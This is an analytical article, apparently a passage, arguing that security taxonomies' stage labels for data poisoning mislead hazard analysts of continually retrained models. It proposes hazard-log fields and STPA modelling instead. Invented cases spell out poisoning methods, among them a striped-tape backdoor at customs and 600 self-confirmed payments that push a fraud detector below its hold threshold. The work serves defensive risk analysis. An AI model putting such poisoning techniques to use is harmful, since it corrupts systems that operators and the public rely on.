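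"Supply chain" causes more confusion because the sources use it for different things. MITRE applies it to members of the public talking to Tay. OWASP's threat matrix uses it for attacks on models obtained from outside suppliers. A company could read "supply-chain compromise" in an assessment based on ATLAS, check all its suppliers, and never consider attacks by its own users.

The sources disagree substantively about planted text because they define poisoning differently. NIST counts an attack as poisoning only if it interferes with training, while MITRE groups attacks by whether their influence lasts. OWASP puts planted text in a runtime category but also includes it in its development-time entry for data poisoning.

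A company that buys a finished model and never retrains it could read NIST's entries on poisoning and conclude that it only needs to check its supplier. It would have to look under indirect prompt injection to learn that a customer's email could change how its assistant behaves next month. ATLAS lists planted memories and poisoned training data under the same tactic, but the company would still have to work out which one it was dealing with before choosing a fix.

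## When does a stage label mislead a hazard analyst, and what could be recorded instead?

A stage label misleads a hazard analyst who takes "training" to mean a period that ends at release. The analyst may then record poisoning as a development fault and close it when the product ships, even though the operator keeps retraining the model.

A taxonomy classifies poisoning as a training-stage attack. The analyst's hazard log, a running list of hazards with their causes, controls and status, has phases such as design, development and operation but no training phase, so the analyst enters the attack under development. The agreed end point for development faults is the verification before release, so the analyst closes the entry once the training data has passed its checks. This is correct for a model that is never trained again, but entering the attack under development is wrong for a continually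 retrained model because its training continues after development has ended.

None of the four taxonomies recommends closing the hazard at release. MITRE, for example, advises cleaning the training data repeatedly if a model keeps learning. If an analyst copies the stage label into the hazard log without the advice, six errors can follow. The invented cases below illustrate them.

### One check at release

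A railway uses a camera system to find cracked rails. The supplier trains it on 100,000 images, an engineer checks the images for tampering, and the analyst marks the entry "corrupted training data" as closed. The railway then retrains the system every week, each time adding 2,000 images that track inspectors have labelled. After a year, 104,000 of the 204,000 training images, or 51%, were added after the only check. The entry is still closed, and its wording gives no one a reason to reopen it.

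Lists of defences can encourage this too. OWASP lists "adversarial pre-deployment testing" among the controls for AI agents with poisoned training. The Israeli think tank INSS (2026) divides defences against poisoning into pre-training prevention, in-training resilience and post-training remediation. In the railway's system, all three stages recur every week, and engineers may be repairing one version while data for the next arrives. The entry should therefore stay open for as long as the railway retrains the system, with a check for each update.

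### The channel's owner and the attacker's access

A lift company predicts door faults with a model that it retrains on the fault codes technicians enter on their phones. The analyst sees the stage label "training data" and assigns the hazard to the data-science team, which encrypts the database and removes duplicate records. But the field-service department runs the phone app and lets subcontractors share a login. One subcontractor, who earns a fee per visit, enters false fault codes for healthy doors. The retrained model predicts more faults at those doors, so technicians visit them more often and fewer are available for the doors that are about to fail. The data-science team may notice the odd codes, but it can't change who is allowed to enter them.

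The label can also lead an analyst to overestimate how much access an attacker needs. NIST's remark that poisoning requires control over the training process can have the same effect. IBM's *Data poisoning risk for AI* lists the attack under "Training data risks" and describes "an adversary or malicious insider" who puts false samples into a training or fine-tuning dataset. This description includes outsiders, but it still suggests that the dataset is a file on a server.

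An online marketplace might remove dangerous phone chargers using a model that learns from buyers' reports. Only three administrators can open the training database, so the analyst gives poisoning a likelihood of 1 out of 5. The severity is 5, so the hazard scores 1 × 5 = 5, below the company's threshold of 10 for further work. But a seller of faulty chargers can pay buyers to report that the chargers are safe. If the analyst had considered this route and chosen a likelihood of 4, the hazard would have scored 20.

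### Comparing and restoring versions

An analyst who regards training as finished tends to see each retraining as a small change to a verified product, and to ask only for a test of that change. Suppose a factory's camera system detects workers without helmets. It misses 2% of them at first, and a new version passes if its miss rate is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the previous version's. If poisoned images make each monthly version 0.4 points worse than the last, every version passes, and after 12 updates the system misses 6.8%. The slowly drifting detector described earlier passed a week-by-week check in the same way. A fixed ceiling of 3% would have stopped the third update, provided the attacker could not reach the source of the test images.

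Restoring an earlier version can fail to remove the effects of poisoning if the fault is dated to when it was noticed. Suppose someone feeds false pressure readings to a water company's leak detector, and the readings first enter the training data for version 7. Nobody notices until version 11 misses a burst pipe. An analyst dates the fault to version 11 in the hazard log, so the company restores version 10, which was also trained on the false readings. If the company keeps only the three versions before the current one, it has no clean copy to restore.

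Google's *Risks* describes backdoors in the definition of a neural network's architecture, which can survive even retraining from scratch on clean data. They come from altered code, so Google classifies them as tampering with the model's source rather than data poisoning. An operator who suspects a backdoor has to know whether it came from the data or the code before choosing a remedy.

### A backdoor entered as two hazards

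A customs office uses a model to choose parcels for inspection from camera images, and retrains it on what inspectors find. A smuggling ring sends harmless parcels sealed with striped tape until the model learns to treat such parcels as safe, then seals contraband with the same tape.

An analyst who sorts causes by stage could split this attack into two entries, one under development for misleading parcels in the training data and one under operation for unusual packaging that confuses the system. If the analyst gives each a 1% chance per year and treats them as independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But the ring carries out the first step so that it can carry out the second, so the true figure would be closer to 1 in 100. Testing can also miss the connection, because a tester who tries striped tape before the poisoned update will find nothing wrong.

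### How the labels travel

These errors depend on people copying a label without its context. The MIT AI Risk Repository shows how this happens. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks from published taxonomies into a database and coded each one by cause and subject. By March 2026, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks (*The AI risk repository*, 2026).

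One of the codes, Timing, can be pre-deployment, post-deployment or Other. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed when end users, not just developers, are using it. They code each risk as its source presents it, so a source's stage label can enter the database unchanged.

PromptRiskDB imports the repository's spreadsheet as well as ATLAS. The table gives the Timing code for ten of the entries on poisoning or backdoors that it has copied. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, and LLM for large language model.)

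| Entry | Timing code |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Pre-deployment |
| Poisoning | Pre-deployment |
| Poisoning Attacks | Pre-deployment |
| Fine-tuning dataset poisoning | Pre-deployment |
| Vulnerability to Poisoning and Backdoors | Pre-deployment |
| Risks of improper content and poisoning in training data | Pre-deployment |
| Backdoors or trojan attacks in GPAI models | Pre-deployment |
| Jailbreak in LLM Malicious Use - Backdoor Attack | Pre-deployment |
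| Insufficient quality control in data collection process | Pre-deployment |
| Risks of exploitation through defects and backdoors | Other |

Nine of the ten are coded pre-deployment. These ten are only a sample, since the repository's subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks alone has 108 records. But the coders did not code security risks in general as pre-deployment. Of 50 records in that subdomain that PromptRiskDB lists with their timing, 32 are post-deployment, 9 are pre-deployment and 9 are Other.

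Slattery and colleagues suggest filtering the database by timing, for instance to find risks that occur after deployment. Someone responsible for a live system might well use that filter, and would miss all ten of these entries.

Some of the nine codes are debatable even under the repository's own rules. A risk that spans the time before and after deployment should get the code Other, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). Yet the entry on general-purpose models describes backdoors that attackers insert during training or fine-tuning and exploit during deployment. The coder may have reasoned that the risk arises when the attacker inserts the backdoor and that exploiting it is a consequence. One person codes each update and refers unclear cases to the rest of the team, so some inconsistency is likely.

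Another of the nine entries cites Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures before uploading them, to damage any model that trains on the altered pictures. An artist who uses it today could affect the next version of an image generator that has been on sale for years. The label "pre-deployment" is accurate for that next version but not for the product.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, includes the MIT taxonomy with the same three timing codes, according to the database's *MIT* page. The MIT AI Risk Repository also reports that an outside governance toolkit has adopted its taxonomies. This is good evidence that people reuse stage labels, though it doesn't show that anyone has closed a hazard because of one.

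PromptRiskDB traces the "Data poisoning" entry to *AI Hazard Management*, a framework for managing the root causes of AI risks. An analyst who looked up that entry in the repository would find its cause labeled as occurring before deployment.

### Hazard analyses that stop at operation

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem, could represent retraining well. The analyst diagrams the system's controllers, which may be people or machines, with the actions each one takes and the feedback it receives. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software that uses machine learning, then has the analyst identify control actions that could lead to a hazard and work out why they might occur. If this leads to a new or changed controller, the analyst repeats the process.

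Most applications of STPA to learning systems model only the system's operation, not its development. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found this in 29 of the 31 studies it surveyed. The other two, both on autonomous vehicles, also modelled development and considered security as well as safety. Qi and colleagues argue that modelling only operation works for ordinary software and hardware, because failures in operation usually give enough information to find the cause. But the cause of a machine-learning failure may lie in data collection or training, and an analysis of operation alone will not find it there.

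The survey did not record whether any of the 31 studies took a stage label from a security taxonomy, so it can't show that labels caused the omission. But if a taxonomy places poisoning in training and the hazard analysis begins at operation, the analysis may miss an attack through retraining. The analyst might reasonably assume that the developers had dealt with it, when the developers had checked only the data they had before release.

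Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension that adds control loops for the stages of the machine-learning life cycle. They describe the life cycle as a spiral, in which data gathered during operation can lead to new models. They also want analysts to include the people who own the data, train the model, build it into a product and use it. This would have helped the lift company by putting the field-service department in the diagram.

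### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, covers continued learning and poisoning in separate paragraphs. For systems that keep learning after they go on the market or into service, paragraph 4 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops). Paragraph 5 requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks that try to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning).

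An analyst who applied only paragraph 4 might plan for honest but biased feedback and overlook dishonest feedback. An analyst who applied only paragraph 5 might protect only the original dataset. The marketplace that learns from buyers' reports needs both paragraphs, because paid reports attack the training data through a feedback loop.

The Act doesn't assign poisoning to a stage, and its wording makes it hard to justify closing the hazard at release. Paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life cycle. Paragraph 5 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and several of those verbs describe work on a running system.

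### In defence of stage labels

NIST did not write its taxonomy for hazard analysis, and the other publishers could say the same of theirs. NIST excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and it does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. A hazard analyst has to consider both those flaws and the acceptable level of risk. But NIST's intended readers include people who deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, and some of them will use its terms in hazard logs.

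The stage is also only one of NIST's five axes. An analyst who recorded all five for the lift company would write "training data control" under the attacker's capabilities, and would then naturally ask who has that control. Copying the whole classification would solve much of the problem, but many of the places where labels end up have no room for it. The MIT repository, for example, has codes for who causes a risk, whether they intend it and when it occurs, but none for what an attacker needs to control.

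For a frozen model, whose parameters never change after release, the label "training" is correct, and verification before release is the proper control. More detailed records would add work without giving the analyst new information.

To find out whether a model is frozen, an analyst can ask whether data collected after release is ever used to update its parameters. Both the operator and the supplier need to answer, because a hospital may never retrain the diagnostic model it bought while the supplier retrains that model on data from all its customers and sends out a new version every quarter.

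### A hazard-log entry for a fraud detector

When a stage label would mislead, the analyst can record the separate events of an attack instead. A card-fraud detector is a useful example because its labels arrive late. Suppose a bank's detector holds suspicious payments until the cardholder confirms them by phone. The bank labels a payment fraudulent if the cardholder rejects it or successfully disputes it later, and genuine otherwise. On the first day of each month, the bank retrains the detector on payments from a six-month period that ended 60 days earlier, so that customers have had time to dispute them.

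Suppose the detector holds a payment if more than 15% of similar past payments were fraudulent. The training data normally contains 100 fraudulent and 400 genuine night-time payments of about €200 to small online shops. Since 20% of these are fraudulent, the detector holds such payments.

A criminal group opens a small online shop. Between 10 and 31 March it makes 600 night-time payments of €200 to the shop with its own cards, and confirms every one that the bank holds. The money returns to the group apart from card fees, which at 2% come to €2,400. Once these payments are in the training data, the share of fraud is

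$$\frac{100}{100 + 400 + 600} \approx 9\%,$$

and the detector stops holding payments of this kind. The group can then use stolen cards at night without anyone phoning the cardholders.

An analyst who relied on the stage label might enter this as "data poisoning, development, data-science team, dataset checked, closed". The entry below has separate fields. The analyst could fill in the middle column before any attack, and the bank would add the right-hand column during an investigation.

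| Field | Before an attack | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Entry channel | Ordinary card payments, which count as genuine unless the cardholder objects | 600 payments to the group's own shop |
| Injection time | Any day while the detector is in use | 10–31 March |
| Learning time | The first monthly retraining at least 60 days after the payment | 1 June |
| Effect time | Any day after that retraining | From 5 June |
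| Data owner | The disputes team for labels; the merchant team for deciding which shops may take cards | The merchant team, which approved the shop |
| Reversibility | The bank can restore a model and exclude payments from training, but may not recover stolen money | Restore the May version and exclude the 600 payments |
| Status | Open for as long as the bank retrains the detector | Open |

The learning time is the most useful field after an attack. Suppose complaints begin in July. If the bank dated the attack by the complaints, it would restore the June version, which had already learned from the planted payments. The May version had not, because its training data ended on 2 March, before the payments were planted.

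As with the spam filter, restoring an earlier version would help only until the next retraining, on 1 August, unless the bank also excluded the planted payments from training. Otherwise they would stay in the training data until the retraining on 1 December. The bank could not delete the payments, because it needs its payment records for other purposes. The detector would be slow to correct itself, since the first stolen-card payments, from 5 June, would not enter the training data until 1 September.

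Naming the data owner changes which controls the analyst considers. The data-science team could look for unusual payments, but each of the 600 is a real payment that a cardholder confirmed. The merchant team knows which shops are new. If the bank trained on at most 50 payments from any new shop, the group could lower the share of fraud only to about 18%, and the detector would keep holding such payments. The group would need at least four shops to change that.

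The entry has weaknesses too. It leaves out how likely the attack is. The bank may also miss some of the planted payments and so underestimate how far back it has to go. The fields suit some systems better than others. In federated learning, for example, the data owners may be thousands of customers who never see the hazard log.

### The same attack in an STPA diagram

An STPA diagram of the bank would contain two loops. In the inner loop, the detector holds payments or lets them through, and the cardholders' confirmations and disputes come back to the bank. In the outer loop, the data-science team uses the same confirmations and disputes as feedback when it replaces the detector with a retrained version. Retraining is therefore part of the running system, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether it counts as development.

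*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations in which a control action can lead to a hazard. Applied to replacing the detector, they give:

| Situation | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | Criminals change their methods and the bank keeps the old detector |
| The action happens and causes a hazard | The bank installs a version that learned from planted payments |
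| The timing or order is wrong | The bank retrains before customers have had time to dispute payments |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The bank suspends updates after an attack and leaves an outdated detector in place for a year |

Only the second row involves poisoning. The other three show what could go wrong if the bank tried to prevent poisoning by retraining less often or at different times, which the hazard-log entry does not cover.

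The analyst asks why an unsafe action might occur only in the next step of the method, where the planted payments would appear as one explanation. The frontier AI study describes a similar case, in which a request for a human audit returns the false answer that a malicious solution is trustworthy. The bank's data-science team is in much the same position, since it acts correctly on feedback that someone has falsified.

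Repeating the analysis after a change is useful here too, because it gives the analyst a chance to notice problems the change could cause. For example, if new shops were limited to 50 payments, the detector would learn little about honest new shops and might hold too many of their customers' payments.

However, the diagram has no dates. It shows that false feedback can reach the data-science team, but not that the feedback takes 60 days to arrive or that the May version is the last clean one. The bank would need the diagram to find the hazard and the log entry to deal with an attack.

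### The same attack on Google's risk map

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of its Secure AI Framework, comes closer than a stage label to providing separate fields. For each risk, it shows where someone could introduce it, where people could recognise or encounter it (Google's term is "exposed"), and where an organisation could mitigate it. Each of these is a part of a system or a step in a process, not a date.

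The first two fit the bank reasonably well. Google says poisoning can happen before an organisation takes in the data, which describes the March payments. It says the risk is exposed during development steps such as filtering and evaluation, and in the model itself when it behaves wrongly. At the bank, these correspond to a check before the June retraining and to the missed fraud afterwards. The map does not record learning time separately, so it would not help the bank choose which version to restore.

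The third field fits poorly because Google writes that proactive mitigation of poisoning "happens early in development", whereas the bank has to screen new payments every month. Yet Google's own definition of data poisoning covers data that organisations use for "training or retraining". Google also mentions that some generative AI applications keep users' queries and responses for continuous learning, but it treats this only as a way for private data to leak.

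Google also names who can mitigate each risk, and for data poisoning it names only model creators, those who train or develop models. This includes the bank if it trains its own detector, though the label doesn't distinguish the data-science team from the merchant team. If the bank instead buys the detector from a supplier and sends back labelled payments for each monthly update, Google calls the bank a model consumer. The map then gives the bank no part in preventing poisoning, even though its staff decide which shops may take cards and which payments count as fraud.
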